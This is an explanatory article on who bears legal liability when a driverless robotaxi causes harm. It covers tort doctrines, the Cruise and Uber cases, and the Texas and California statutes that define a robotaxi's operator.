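# Who is liable when a robotaxi has no driver

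## How liability for a car crash works, with and without a driver

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver on board. An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all of the driving within set limits, replaces the driver. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) and says it provides more than half a million rides each week (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*).

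Liability is legal responsibility for harm, which usually means paying for it. American law on road crashes developed around the driver, whom victims sue, insurers cover and police ticket or arrest. A robotaxi has no such person. Many lawyers and engineers conclude that the company behind the system is the only party left to hold responsible, while others doubt that it will be held responsible in practice. Most of the relevant law is state law, so the details vary by state.

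### An ordinary crash

Suppose a florist's employee is delivering flowers in the shop's van at dusk. She glances at her phone, drifts into the bicycle lane and hits a cyclist riding without lights, who breaks his leg. His damages for medical bills, lost wages and pain come to $200,000.

His most obvious claim is against the driver for *negligence*, the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists what an injured person must prove: the driver owed him a duty of care, she breached it, he suffered an injury that the law recognizes, and the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, he must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the connection between them was direct enough that the driver could reasonably have anticipated harm of that kind. California judges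 give jurors a shorter list, from the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024): the defendant was negligent, the claimant suffered harm, and the negligence was "a substantial factor" in causing it. Jurors rarely need an engineer to help them decide these questions, because most of them drive and a phone record may be enough evidence.

The driver probably does not have $200,000, so the cyclist will sue the florist too. Under *vicarious liability*, an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits while doing the employer's business, even if the employer was careful. If the driver had borrowed the van for a weekend trip, the florist would ordinarily owe nothing on this ground. The florist is vicariously liable only if the driver was negligent.

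If the driver had instead been watching the road and braked in time, but the brakes failed, the cyclist's best claim would be *product liability*, against the companies that made and sold the van. In its strict form, this claim doesn't require proof of carelessness. According to the Congressional Research Service, the cyclist would have to prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. One reason courts give for this rule is that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than an injured individual can.

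Much then depends on what counts as a "defect". The American Law Institute is a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and courts often follow its summaries of the law. Its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* distinguishes three kinds of defect, and courts have widely adopted this scheme, according to CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*.

A *manufacturing defect* is a flaw in one unit that departs from the maker's own design. An early Brookings paper on driverless cars gives the example of a company that accidentally ships one car with prototype braking software, which has a bug that the finished version lacks. The company is liable for a crash caused by the bug even if it took all possible care.

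A *design defect* is present in every unit, because the design itself is unsafe. Courts often apply a risk-utility test, asking whether an alternative design would have reduced the danger without spoiling the product or adding needless cost. The 1998 Restatement ties design defects to foreseeable risks. Brookings points out that this brings them closer to negligence than to strict liability. Claimants may therefore get less than the term "strict liability" implies.

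*Failure to warn* means that a maker did not tell people enough about a product's risks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig applies all three kinds to an ADS in *Self-Driving Vehicles*. A faulty sensor would be a manufacturing defect, software that fails to predict what pedestrians will do would be a design defect, and poor disclosure of the conditions in which the system can drive would be a failure to warn.

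The cyclist's missing lights matter under *comparative fault*, which divides damages by share of the blame. If the jury assigns him 20% of the blame, he recovers $160,000 of his $200,000. In many states, a claimant who bears most of the blame recovers nothing. Juries use the same rule to divide blame between defendants. In a case over a fatal crash involving a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature, the jury assigned 33% of the blame to Tesla and 67% to the driver, according to Legal Examiner.

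All of this money compensates the victim. For particularly egregious conduct, courts can also award *punitive damages*, whose only purpose is to punish. The Constitution and state statutes limit their size. A glance at a phone would not normally qualify, but a florist who knew the van's brakes were failing and sent it out anyway might face them.

In most crashes, though, an insurer pays. Forty-nine states and the District of Columbia require drivers to carry liability insurance, which pays the other side's costs when the policyholder is at fault (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, 2017). New Hampshire instead asks drivers to show that they can pay. Personal policies typically exclude business use, so the florist needs a commercial policy, which usually has higher limits, according to *Auto Insurance*, from the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. Some states add no-fault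 coverage. In Minnesota, an injured person's own policy first pays medical bills and lost wages, regardless of fault, up to a limit of at least $40,000. The State of Minnesota allows a claim against the other driver once the losses pass certain thresholds.

An insurer that has paid a claim can also try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, which lawyers call subrogation. If the brakes caused the crash, the florist's insurer may pay the cyclist and then seek the money from the van's maker.

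### Supervised cars and driverless cars

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation. At Levels 0 to 2 a human drives. The car may warn her, brake in an emergency, or (at Level 2) steer and control its speed at the same time, but she must supervise constantly. According to PAVE's chart *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), she is driving even when her feet are off the pedals and she is not steering. At Level 3 the system drives in limited conditions, such as a traffic jam, and a human must take over when the system asks. At Level 4 the system drives within a limited area or set of conditions and never needs a human to take over. A Level 5 system would do the same everywhere. Robotaxis are at Level 4. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the term "automated driving system" (ADS) covers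 only Levels 3 to 5.

Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* stresses that the levels describe features rather than whole cars. One car may have features at several levels. The levels are engineering categories and don't by themselves determine who the legal driver is. Some state statutes name a person or a company as the driver.

Liability for a crash depends mainly on whether the car needs a human to supervise it. *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* (Changing Lanes) quotes Tesla's manual for its supervised system, which tells the owner, "You are responsible for the speed and control of your vehicle at all times". After a crash in such a car, both the driver and the maker can be sued. When a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman, her family sued both Tesla and the driver. The driver says that Autopilot was on (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal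 Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). Liability is less clear at Level 3, where the car drives itself but can ask the human to take over. If the request comes too late, or the human does not respond, both the maker and the human may be exposed to liability. Greenberg Traurig notes that some carmakers have retreated from Level 3 for that reason.

Put a robotaxi in place of the florist's van, and several of the cyclist's claims change. He has no driver to sue for negligence. The passenger is an unlikely substitute: in the 1930s and 1940s some victims sued the passengers of the taxis that hit them, and courts rejected the idea, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith told Fortune (2020). Vicarious liability also loses its footing, since software is not an employee and cannot commit a wrong for an employer to answer for. (Some scholars would fill that gap by holding the computer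 to a human driver's standard.)

The cyclist can still make two kinds of claim against the company. One is that the company's own people were negligent, for instance in how they tested or maintained the car. Brookings gives the example of engineers who test an automatic braking system only on dry roads, after which it fails in the rain. The other is that the ADS is a defective product. Claimants often make both claims. Jenifer Hanki, a San Francisco cyclist, alleges that a Waymo passenger opened a door into her path in February 2025 while a second Waymo was moving into the bicycle lane. She has sued Waymo and Alphabet for negligence and strict product liability, among other claims, and says the car's exit-warning system failed to alert the passenger, according to Baller Alert's *Robotaxi Lawsuits*. No court has ruled on whether her account is true.

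Comparative fault still applies when a car has no driver, and sometimes it will clear the robotaxi. *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* (The Machine Record, 2026) describes a crash in Phoenix on November 16, 2026, in which a car traveling at speed hit a stopped Waymo and pushed it into another Waymo. Police were still investigating but said speed may have contributed. A human driver may well be at fault in a crash like that.

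With robotaxis, responsibility for insurance moves from individuals to fleet operators. Before starting regular robotaxi service in California, a company must show the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that it can pay court judgments, through an insurance policy, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance. The California Code of Regulations set the amount at $5 million for test permits (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.04*, 2014). Buchanan and Myers explain in *Insurance for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) that large fleets may pay for routine crashes themselves and buy insurance only for catastrophes.

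The insurer Travelers has warned that if product liability were the only route to compensation, people would face long and complex litigation over a dented fender. Travelers has an interest in selling motor insurance, but its point is sound, because a claim worth a few thousand dollars cannot pay for a team of software experts. Britain addressed this problem in a 2018 statute that has the motor insurer pay the victim first and then seek the money from the manufacturer.

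### The companies and people behind a ride

A passenger sees one brand on the door. Behind it there may be as many as seven parties:

- The *developer* builds the ADS.
- The *vehicle maker* builds the car. The Chinese carmaker Zeekr, for example, makes the Ojai, which carries Waymo's sixth-generation system.
- The *fleet owner* holds title to the cars and may be a leasing company or an investor.
- The *ride-hailing platform* runs the app in which the passenger books the trip and accepts the terms.
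- The *depot contractor* cleans, charges and repairs the cars. A worn tire or a dirty sensor may be its fault.
- *Remote staff* help from a distance. California's rules separate remote drivers, who do some or all of the driving in real time, from remote assistants, who give the vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage.
- The *insurer* covers one or more of the others, and may pursue another of them after paying.

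The *operator*, meaning the company that runs the service, usually fills several of these roles. Waymo develops the ADS and runs the service but buys the cars from other companies. Tesla also makes its own cars. It launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, according to Nolo's *Who Is Liable in a Self-Driving Car Crash?*. The arrangement matters to an injured person because the more roles one company fills, the fewer other companies it can blame. Claimants' lawyers often respond by suing every company involved. FreightWaves's *Autonomous trucking faces growing product liability risks* describes this "kitchen sink approach" for driverless trucks, with the software developer, the vehicle maker and the fleet all as possible defendants.

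### Four kinds of accountability

The florist's driver could pay damages, get a traffic ticket, face prosecution and lose her license, all for the same glance at her phone. People call each of these accountability, but a robotaxi company may face one of them and escape the rest.

The clearest case involves Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors funded. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her, stopped, then moved again, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

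*Damages* are a private matter between the victim and whoever harmed her. Cruise settled with the woman, and Baller Alert, citing Bloomberg, puts the amount between $8 million and $12 million. Such a settlement compensates the victim without a court deciding who was at fault.

*Traffic penalties* do not depend on anyone getting hurt. A human driver who gets a ticket pays a fine and, after enough violations, loses her license. But police long had nobody to ticket when a driverless car made an illegal turn. Since 2026, California officers have been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer flags a danger of injury. The notice carries no set penalty, and it is unclear what the DMV will do with one, according to the California State Assembly paper *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026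 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

*Prosecution* is the state's case against a wrongdoer, which it must prove beyond reasonable doubt. *An Introduction to American Tort Law* describes a lower standard for a person suing for damages, who must show only that her account is more likely true than not. Cruise was penalized for its reporting, not for the driving itself. In a Justice Department case, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Separately, it agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, over its reports of the crash.

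*Losing a permit* stops a company from operating its cars. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing a video before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a driver, and General Motors later stopped funding it. Losing the permit probably hurt Cruise far more than the settlement did.

At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. Rules it adopted in April 2026 also let it shrink a fleet, limit its area or hours, or require a person on board. On November 11, 2026, it barred Waymo from California freeways by restricting the company's deployment and driverless-testing permits (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Three Waymos had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that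 were slowing traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the construction zone. If so, no one there would have had an injury to sue over.

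## The argument that the developer is the only party left to blame

With no driver to sue, the injured cyclist's lawyer will turn to the company behind the robotaxi. The usual reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone must answer when bad driving injures a person.
2. The passenger in a robotaxi does not drive it.
3. No employee or contractor of the company drives it either.
4. The company chose, built and controls the system that does drive it.
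5. So the company must answer for the bad driving.

The demand that someone answer for a crash is a moral one, and tort law does not guarantee that anyone will. A victim who can prove neither negligence nor a defect usually bears his own loss. A robotaxi's passenger does not drive, and courts long ago refused to let victims sue taxi passengers for the same reason. Whether an employee or contractor drives depends on both the facts and what the law counts as driving, since remote assistants advise the cars.

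The premise that the company chose, built and controls the system is factual too, and it fits some deployments, such as Waymo's, better than others. If a developer sells its system to a separate fleet operator, "the company" refers to two companies, since one built the system, the other chose it, and both may have some control over it.

The legal conclusion follows only if whoever controls a driving system is liable for how it drives, and the premises do not establish that rule. Vicarious liability provides such a rule for employees but not for software, so unless a statute provides otherwise, the victim must prove more than a bad maneuver. People who say that the developer is the *only* party left also assume that nobody else helped to cause the crash.

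### Who has made the argument

Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, gave one of the bluntest versions of this argument in Robohub's *GM accepts all liability in robocars, and other news* (2017). He thought there had never been any doubt that the creators of these cars would be liable for accidents the cars cause. If they tried to avoid it, he wrote, "the liability would fall to them in the court system". His claim covered only those accidents. If another driver was at fault, he expected the company to recover its money from that driver.

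Templeton was responding to news that General Motors would "take full responsibility" for crashes during autonomous trips. The news, which was weaker than his headline, came from an interview that Warwick Stirling, GM's head of innovation, gave to the Australian motoring site CarAdvice in October 2017. *GM's autonomous cars to take responsibility in driverless crashes?* paraphrases Stirling as promising full responsibility, but quotes him as saying that "if the driver is not driving, the driver is not liable". He expected a combination of the fleet owner, the carmaker and the service provider to cover the insurance. A GM spokesperson later told the site that the company had taken no official position on liability. Stirling supported the premise that the passenger does not drive, but he did not say that one company would bear all the liability.

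Other carmakers had gone further two years earlier. Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, promised that Volvo would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Google, whose car project later became Waymo, and Mercedes-Benz told *60 Minutes* that they would accept liability if their technology was at fault, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Who's at fault when a self-driving car crashes?*. That condition matters because the parties to a disputed crash are usually arguing about whether the technology was at fault.

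The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith gives the argument a firmer basis by relying on what a company has told people as well as on what it has built. In *The Trustworthy Automated Driving Company*, Smith (2019) wrote, "Companies drive automated vehicles". He told Morris (2020), in *Who's liable when a self-driving car collides with another vehicle?*, that a company that puts a truly driverless car on the road promises the public that the user is not the driver, and that from then on "the company is driving through its technology". Some of the industry seems to take a similar view. Frank Menchaca, an executive at SAE International, told Morris that a safety consortium including Ford, GM and Toyota works on the assumption that "ultimately the manufacturer is responsible for the behavior of the system".

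Robert Rabin, a scholar of tort law at Stanford, makes a more limited claim. In Stanford Law School's *Fully Autonomous Vehicles Hit the Streets*, he notes that the overwhelming majority of car accident claims now rest on driver negligence. He expects far fewer claims once autonomous vehicles dominate the roads, with a much higher proportion alleging a product defect. He thinks drivers and other third parties will contribute very little by then. But he expects this to happen in the relatively distant future, and robotaxis today share the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians who also make mistakes.

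Rabin also doubts that victims will easily prove their claims, despite the cars' many cameras. To prove a design defect, a claimant generally has to show that a *reasonable alternative design* existed. With a driving system that learns and receives updates, this becomes a highly technical question, which Rabin says judges and juries are not well equipped to assess.

In 2018 he and Kenneth Abraham of the University of Virginia proposed a federal fund that would compensate injured people without proof of a defect. Manufacturers would pay for the fund through assessments, and it would start only once a substantial proportion of vehicles were autonomous. They accept that manufacturers should pay, but they would spread the cost across the industry. Their proposal also suggests that they do not trust ordinary lawsuits to make developers compensate victims.

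### Uber and the contractor defense

A ride-hailing company with human drivers can say that a driver who drove badly does not work for it. A recent case over a death in California shows how strong that defense is and what happens to it when there is no driver.

On August 12, 2023, Emily Normandin-Parker, 23, ordered an Uber for herself and a friend after a night out in Newport Beach. The friend vomited in the car. The driver, Vu Tran, pulled over in a gore point, the triangle of pavement between a highway and its ramp, and argued with the friend about a cleaning fee. Normandin-Parker got out and wandered into traffic, where a passing vehicle killed her. Tran drove to the next exit and called Uber about the fee.

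Her parents' claim went to a private arbitrator, as Uber's terms of service require. The arbitrator, retired judge Richard Stone, awarded them $20 million each in July 2026, and their lawyers released the award that September, according to Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver's negligence* (2026). The friend received $300,000.

Uber had described itself as a technology platform that connects riders with "independent third-party drivers". Proposition 22, which California voters had passed, lets such platforms treat their drivers as independent contractors, and companies are not ordinarily vicariously liable for contractors. Stone ruled that the measure "does not immunize Uber from vicarious liability" (Barmann, 2026, *Uber Ordered to Pay $40 Million to Parents of Woman Killed*). He had pointed out in an earlier ruling that the key voter materials never mentioned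 the companies' liability. He found Uber and Tran jointly responsible. Uber maintains that he was wrong, and an arbitrator's decision sets no precedent.

Uber lost on similar points elsewhere in 2026, though for different reasons. In March another arbitrator held it liable for a passenger's injuries after her driver lost control on a wet off-ramp. He relied on section 5354 of California's Public Utilities Code, which treats the acts of anyone providing a permitted service with the permit holder's approval as the permit holder's own. Employment status was irrelevant, according to *Uber/Lyft are liable for the drivers they put on the road* (Homampour, 2026). In April a federal judge hearing a sexual assault case ruled that Uber was a *common carrier*, a business that transports the public, and therefore could not delegate its duty to carry the passenger safely (Varona, 2026, *Uber Had 'Non-Delegable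 Duty,' Judge Finds In Assault MDL*).

Homampour, who represents claimants, says Uber has won other arbitrations with this defense. He attributes those wins to claimants lacking the resources to argue the point fully.

If the car has no driver, the operator can no longer say that an independent contractor did the driving. Three related defenses remain:

- *Someone else's contractor was careless.* An operator could blame its depot contractor for a dirty sensor. The defense may fail in California, where the state's supreme court held in 1952 that a licensed highway carrier cannot delegate its safety duties to an independent contractor.
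- *We only run the app.* This remains plausible if one company takes the booking and another supplies the driving system. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber handles fleet logistics for Waymo's cars, while Waymo keeps responsibility for the ADS, according to Changing Lanes. Uber could say there, with more justice than in Newport Beach, that another company did the driving.
- *The victim was at fault.* Uber blamed Normandin-Parker's death on the two women's "extreme intoxication". A robotaxi company could make the same argument.

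So the operator loses its best defense. But the victim also loses a basis for holding the operator liable, because the driver's negligence was what made Uber liable. In another sexual assault case, a jury in February 2026 held Uber liable only because the driver was its "apparent agent", meaning that Uber had led passengers to think he acted for it. The jury did not find that Uber itself had been negligent or that its safety systems were defective (Fortune, 2026).

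Suppose a robotaxi had stopped in that gore point because a passenger was sick, and had opened its doors beside moving traffic. Stone could find that Tran stopped there "in a fit of anger" when he could easily have chosen a safe place. Software cannot act in anger and is nobody's agent in the ordinary sense, so the parents would have to show that the company carelessly designed or tested how its cars choose where to stop, or that a reasonable alternative design would have led the car to a better place. They might well succeed, since stopping in a gore point is an obvious mistake, but they would probably need help from engineers.

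The common-carrier rule might spare passengers some of that work. California requires carriers of people to use "utmost care and diligence", and the carrier owes this duty whether or not it employs a driver. If courts apply the rule to robotaxis, an injured passenger would have a stronger claim than the lack of a driver suggests. The rule would not help the cyclist, who was not a passenger.

### The objections

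Geoffrey Wyatt's *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless Vehicles* (2019) is the most thorough reply to the argument. Wyatt is a partner at Skadden, a law firm that defends companies against product claims, so his readers include the manufacturers in question. He accepts that automation will probably change who gets sued but denies, for several reasons, that manufacturers will bear all the liability.

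The most basic objection is that sometimes nobody is liable. Courts recognize that no product can be completely safe. Wyatt writes that in many states, a manufacturer generally escapes liability if it took reasonable care and its product met the state of the art. He imagines a pedestrian who steps into the road a split second before the car arrives. Even the fastest computer with the sharpest cameras may fail to identify her in time. If no feasible system could have avoided the collision, the law doesn't require anyone to be held liable, and she or her family bears the loss.

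*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) raises a harder version of this problem, in which an automated fleet reroutes itself into a dangerous area because of flawed real-time map data. The cars did drive badly, but it may be impossible to identify a single design flaw or programming error, and so to attribute fault to the operator or the manufacturer. With a human driver, a jury could ask why she kept going. The paper still treats negligence and product liability as the basic legal tools for harm from AI products.

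Other road users also cause crashes. In one of Wyatt's cases, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a car abandoned on a highway, and the Tesla's driver sued both Tesla and the abandoned car's owner. In another, a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, sued GM over a 2017 collision with one of its self-driving test cars in San Francisco. GM said that its car had aborted a lane change and was returning to the center of its lane when Nilsson, who was riding between lanes, moved over and hit it. GM also cited a police report that found Nilsson responsible, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Blame Game*. The company settled in 2018, so no court decided who was at fault.

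Companies can still blame someone else when no human is in the vehicle. A cyclist who hit an Avride delivery robot in Austin in 2024 sued, alleging that the robot had failed to yield. Avride blamed the cyclist's negligence, according to Axios' *Assigning blame when robots drive*. Axios also found at least 16 collisions involving Waymo cars in Austin over three months in federal data, but the data did not show who was at fault. A regulator can therefore learn little from a company's crash count about how much the company should pay.

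Companies that supply parts for the vehicles or maintain them could also be blamed. An ADS needs processors, cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with lasers), maps and communications, and Wyatt considers it nearly certain that carmakers will not make all of them. When these parts work together, it can be hard to tell which one failed. One Tesla owner whose car failed to brake for stopped traffic also sued the service center that had replaced a sensor. In a case over a fatal collision with a roadside crash cushion, the claimants sued both the carmaker and the State of California, alleging that the state had maintained the cushion badly.

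Finally, Wyatt considers hackers. A person who breaks into a car's systems and causes a crash would be the main defendant, if anyone could identify him. The cloud provider whose platform he broke into might be liable too, and so might an owner who failed to install a security patch.

These objections do not all apply equally to robotaxis. Wyatt counted at least four product liability suits over autonomous driving technology. Three involved Teslas that needed constant supervision, and the fourth was Nilsson's, in which the test car had a safety driver. Much of his case for shared fault depends on a human who should have been watching the road, and a robotaxi has no such human. Wyatt himself says drivers will share the blame only as long as they have a role. His example of the missing security patch even works against his argument here, because the owner who failed to install it would be a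 fleet company.

Another weakness of the supplier objection is that a manufacturer that builds a defective component into its product is ordinarily liable for the defect along with the component's maker. The cyclist can therefore still sue the developer over a bad lidar unit. The developer may then recover some or all of the money from its supplier, but that is a matter between the two companies. The objections about careless road users, outside repair firms and unavoidable crashes remain just as strong when there is no driver.

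Smith reaches a similar position from the other direction. He thinks that companies drive these vehicles, yet when Morris asked him who would be liable for a crash, he answered, "It depends". The two views are compatible. To say that the company drives is to identify whose conduct the court should examine, and a driver whom the court examines may turn out to have done nothing wrong. Smith expects an obvious failure, such as a lost wheel, a faulty lidar or a stop sign that the system had miscoded, to leave the manufacturer liable in most cases. For subtler errors of judgment he suggests three tests:

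- Did the system perform as well as a competent human driver? If it did not, that suggests a defect.
- Did it perform at least as well as comparable systems?
- Did it perform better than the last system that caused this kind of harm?

Smith hopes courts will adopt the last of these tests, which would be new. He reasons that "once something has happened, it has been foreseen". A human driver learns mostly from her own mistakes, but a developer can use one car's crash to improve every car in its fleet. Under this test, each crash that a developer failed to learn from would therefore weaken its legal position. The comparison with a human driver could instead favor the developer. Smith notes that courts may apply it to a system's overall record rather than to the particular crash, so a company with a good safety record might escape liability for a mistake that a careful human would not have made.

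### The driver's share or the whole bill

The argument can mean that the driver's share of the blame moves to a company, or that one company bears the whole cost of the crash. A worked example shows how much these two claims differ.

The cyclist without lights in the earlier example has losses of $200,000. If a delivery truck had also parked illegally in the bicycle lane, a jury might assign 50% of the blame to the florist's driver, 30% to the trucker and 20% to the cyclist. The florist's driver, or the florist on her behalf, would then owe $100,000. If a robotaxi made the same mistake in place of the van and the driver's share moved to the company, the company would also owe $100,000. If the company were liable for everything, it would owe $200,000, including the trucker's and the cyclist's shares.

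The premises support only the first of these results. They show that the company can be blamed for the driving and that the passenger and the absent driver can't. They have no bearing on the trucker, who is as careless as before. To make the company pay the full $200,000, a legislature would need a rule that applies regardless of other people's fault, such as some reformers' proposal that robotaxi operators must always pay.

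The cyclist might not receive even the $100,000. The jury could blame the florist's driver because she looked at her phone. To recover anything from the robotaxi company for the same swerve, he must prove negligence or a defect. If he succeeds, several companies may still split the payment, though the developer is likely to pay most of it where it also runs the service, as Waymo does.

The driver's share of the blame can also be zero. If the police confirm that a speeding car caused the Phoenix crash, there is no driver's blame to pass to Waymo, because a human at the wheel of its stopped car would not have been liable.

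## Finding who the law treats as the driver

Several legislatures have already defined who counts as a robotaxi's driver, so it helps to check the law before arguing about whether a developer should be liable for a crash. Depending on the law, the driver may be the software itself, the car's owner, the company that holds the permit, the manufacturer, or a person driving the car remotely. The definition usually determines who receives a traffic ticket, but it has much less effect on who must compensate an injured cyclist.

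The word "operator" causes much of the confusion. In business it means the company that runs the service. In Texas traffic law it means the software. In California it means the person in the driver's seat or, if that seat is empty, whoever switches the system on.

### Reading the statute

Suppose the robotaxi that drifted into the bicycle lane and broke the cyclist's leg was driving in Austin. His lawyer, a police officer and a prosecutor would all open the Texas Transportation Code, and each would need a different provision. Four checks help them find it:

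1. Who does the text define as the driver or operator?
2. Do any words limit that definition to one purpose, such as "solely"?
3. Which provisions impose a ticket, a criminal charge, an insurance duty or the loss of a permit, and whom do they name?
4. Is this the current version?

The version of the statute matters because lawmakers can change who counts as the operator, as Texas did in 2025. Texas law had for years treated the owner of the automated driving system as the operator "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance" with traffic and motor vehicle laws. FindLaw's *Texas Transportation Code* displays that old wording in a version last updated in January 2024, so a lawyer who relied on it today would name the wrong operator.

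### Texas makes the software the operator

Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, an engaged automated driving system (ADS) "is the operator of the vehicle, including for purposes of assessing compliance" with traffic laws. Previously, the owner was the operator "solely" for those purposes.

In Texas, police must issue any citation for a robotaxi to the *authorization holder*, the company with the state permit, rather than to the software. For other driverless cars, the citation goes to the owner. Privately owned cars in personal use need no authorization, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, so a private owner could get a ticket for a turn her car made while she was asleep in the back seat.

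The authorization holder does not have to be the developer. If a fleet company bought an ADS from a developer and obtained the permit itself, the fleet company would receive the citations.

The Texas law barely mentions remote staff. It defines a "human driver" as a natural person *in* the vehicle, which excludes anyone working remotely. The closest role to a remote one is the "fleet support specialist", whom emergency crews must be able to reach while the car is running.

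SB 2807 creates one criminal offense, a misdemeanor for running a commercial driverless service without an authorization or without giving the state a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the cars. Each day counts as a separate offense, and a company can be convicted. The offense applies to a *person* who "operates" the vehicle, although the same subchapter makes the software the operator. Here, "operates" can only sensibly mean running the business.

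None of this establishes whom to charge if a robotaxi kills someone. The prosecutor would have to use ordinary criminal law and prove the guilt of a person or a company. The post-collision provision is even less helpful. It requires "the automated motor vehicle", a person acting on its behalf, or any human driver to comply with the state's crash duties, such as stopping. If an empty car drives away, that wording does not identify which person has broken the law.

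The main requirement on damages is insurance. A driverless car must carry at least the coverage the law requires for its type and use, and SB 2807 applies the insurance rules for ride-hailing drivers to robotaxis. But the text has no rule on when the company is liable.

The word "including" is open to dispute. A company could argue that the ADS is the operator for every purpose, so nobody else can be liable for how the car drove. The cyclist's lawyer could reply that lawmakers sent the citations to the company because software cannot pay, and that SB 2807 does not abolish existing claims. The lawyer has the better argument for claims about the company's own carelessness or a defective product, since these never depended on who the operator was. It is unsettled whether the company is also liable for the software's driving, as an employer is for an employee's.

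### The first months of the Texas permits

The authorization rules became enforceable on May 28, 2026. An applicant mostly vouches for itself. It, or the manufacturer, acknowledges in writing that each vehicle:

- can obey traffic law;
- has a recording device;
- complies with federal safety standards;
- can bring itself to a safe stop if the system fails;
- is registered and insured.

The DMV must approve any complete application. The authorization is free and does not expire. Applicants don't have to accept liability for crashes, though some reformers would require them to.

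Taking an authorization away is harder. The DMV must determine that a vehicle is unsafe and endangers the public, meaning that its operation has caused or is likely to cause *serious bodily injury*. In Texas criminal law, that term covers only death and grave harm, such as permanent disfigurement or the lasting loss of use of a limb. The cyclist's broken leg might not qualify if it healed well. The DMV must also give the company time to fix the problem and certify the fix. If the company fails to do so and the DMV acts, the company can appeal, and it gets its authorization back automatically if the state misses the 60-day deadline for a hearing.

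The department can act immediately when paperwork is missing or outdated, but it has told the public that it is unlikely to act on safety complaints below the serious-injury threshold. Cities can't act on those complaints themselves, because SB 2807 bars them from regulating driverless cars.

The new system's clearest result so far is a count of the fleets. When the rules took effect, Waymo had registered 577 vehicles in Texas and Tesla had registered 42, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026). Nobody outside the companies had known Tesla's number before then. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had earlier talked of 500 robotaxis in Austin alone by the end of 2025. The state also opened an online complaint process, announced in the Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

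Tesla got its authorization. The Miami Herald reported that the state had approved its 42 Model Ys and that Tesla appeared to have used the chance to certify them itself. In September the company began offering rides in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel and which passengers cannot control in an emergency, as Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026) describes. (SB 2807 had conveniently exempted robotaxis from the rule that ride-hailing cars must have four doors. The Cybercab has two.)

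A day later, federal regulators began investigating whether the Cybercab complies with safety rules, according to CultureMap Austin's *Feds launch probe into Tesla's new steering-wheel-free taxis in Austin* (2026). A finding against Tesla would matter in Texas too, because applicants there must vouch for compliance with federal standards, among other things. But to cancel the authorization, the DMV would still have to show that the cars endangered the public, unless Tesla had also failed to update its paperwork.

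Tesla's Texas list had reached 1,107 Cybercabs by late November, though riders had logged only 518 of them, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026). If that count is right, Tesla's authorization was probably still active.

### California sends the notice to the manufacturer

*California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), in the AGORA archive of AI laws, uses a different definition. When nobody is in the driver's seat, the operator is the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". That could be the company that sends the car out or, on a literal reading, even a passenger who taps a button to start the ride.

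Little depends on the answer, because the provisions with consequences name the *manufacturer*. AB 1777 defines this as the company that builds a vehicle with autonomous technology, or that later installs the technology in someone else's vehicle. A developer that installs its ADS in a car another company built without one is therefore the manufacturer under California law. Neither state's law comes closer than this to naming the developer.

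The manufacturer also receives the notices of noncompliance that police have been able to issue since July 1, 2026. Each notice must give the alleged violation, the time and place, and the license plate. The officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, but the operator does not receive it, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). An official quoted in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* said this is because the manufacturer is "responsible for correcting the behavior".

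These notices are closer to official complaints than to tickets, though many people call them tickets, as KTVU does in its headline *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. AB 1777 sets no fine. The DMV reviews each notice, and KTVU reports that repeated or severe violations may lead to increasingly strong measures, up to the loss of a permit.

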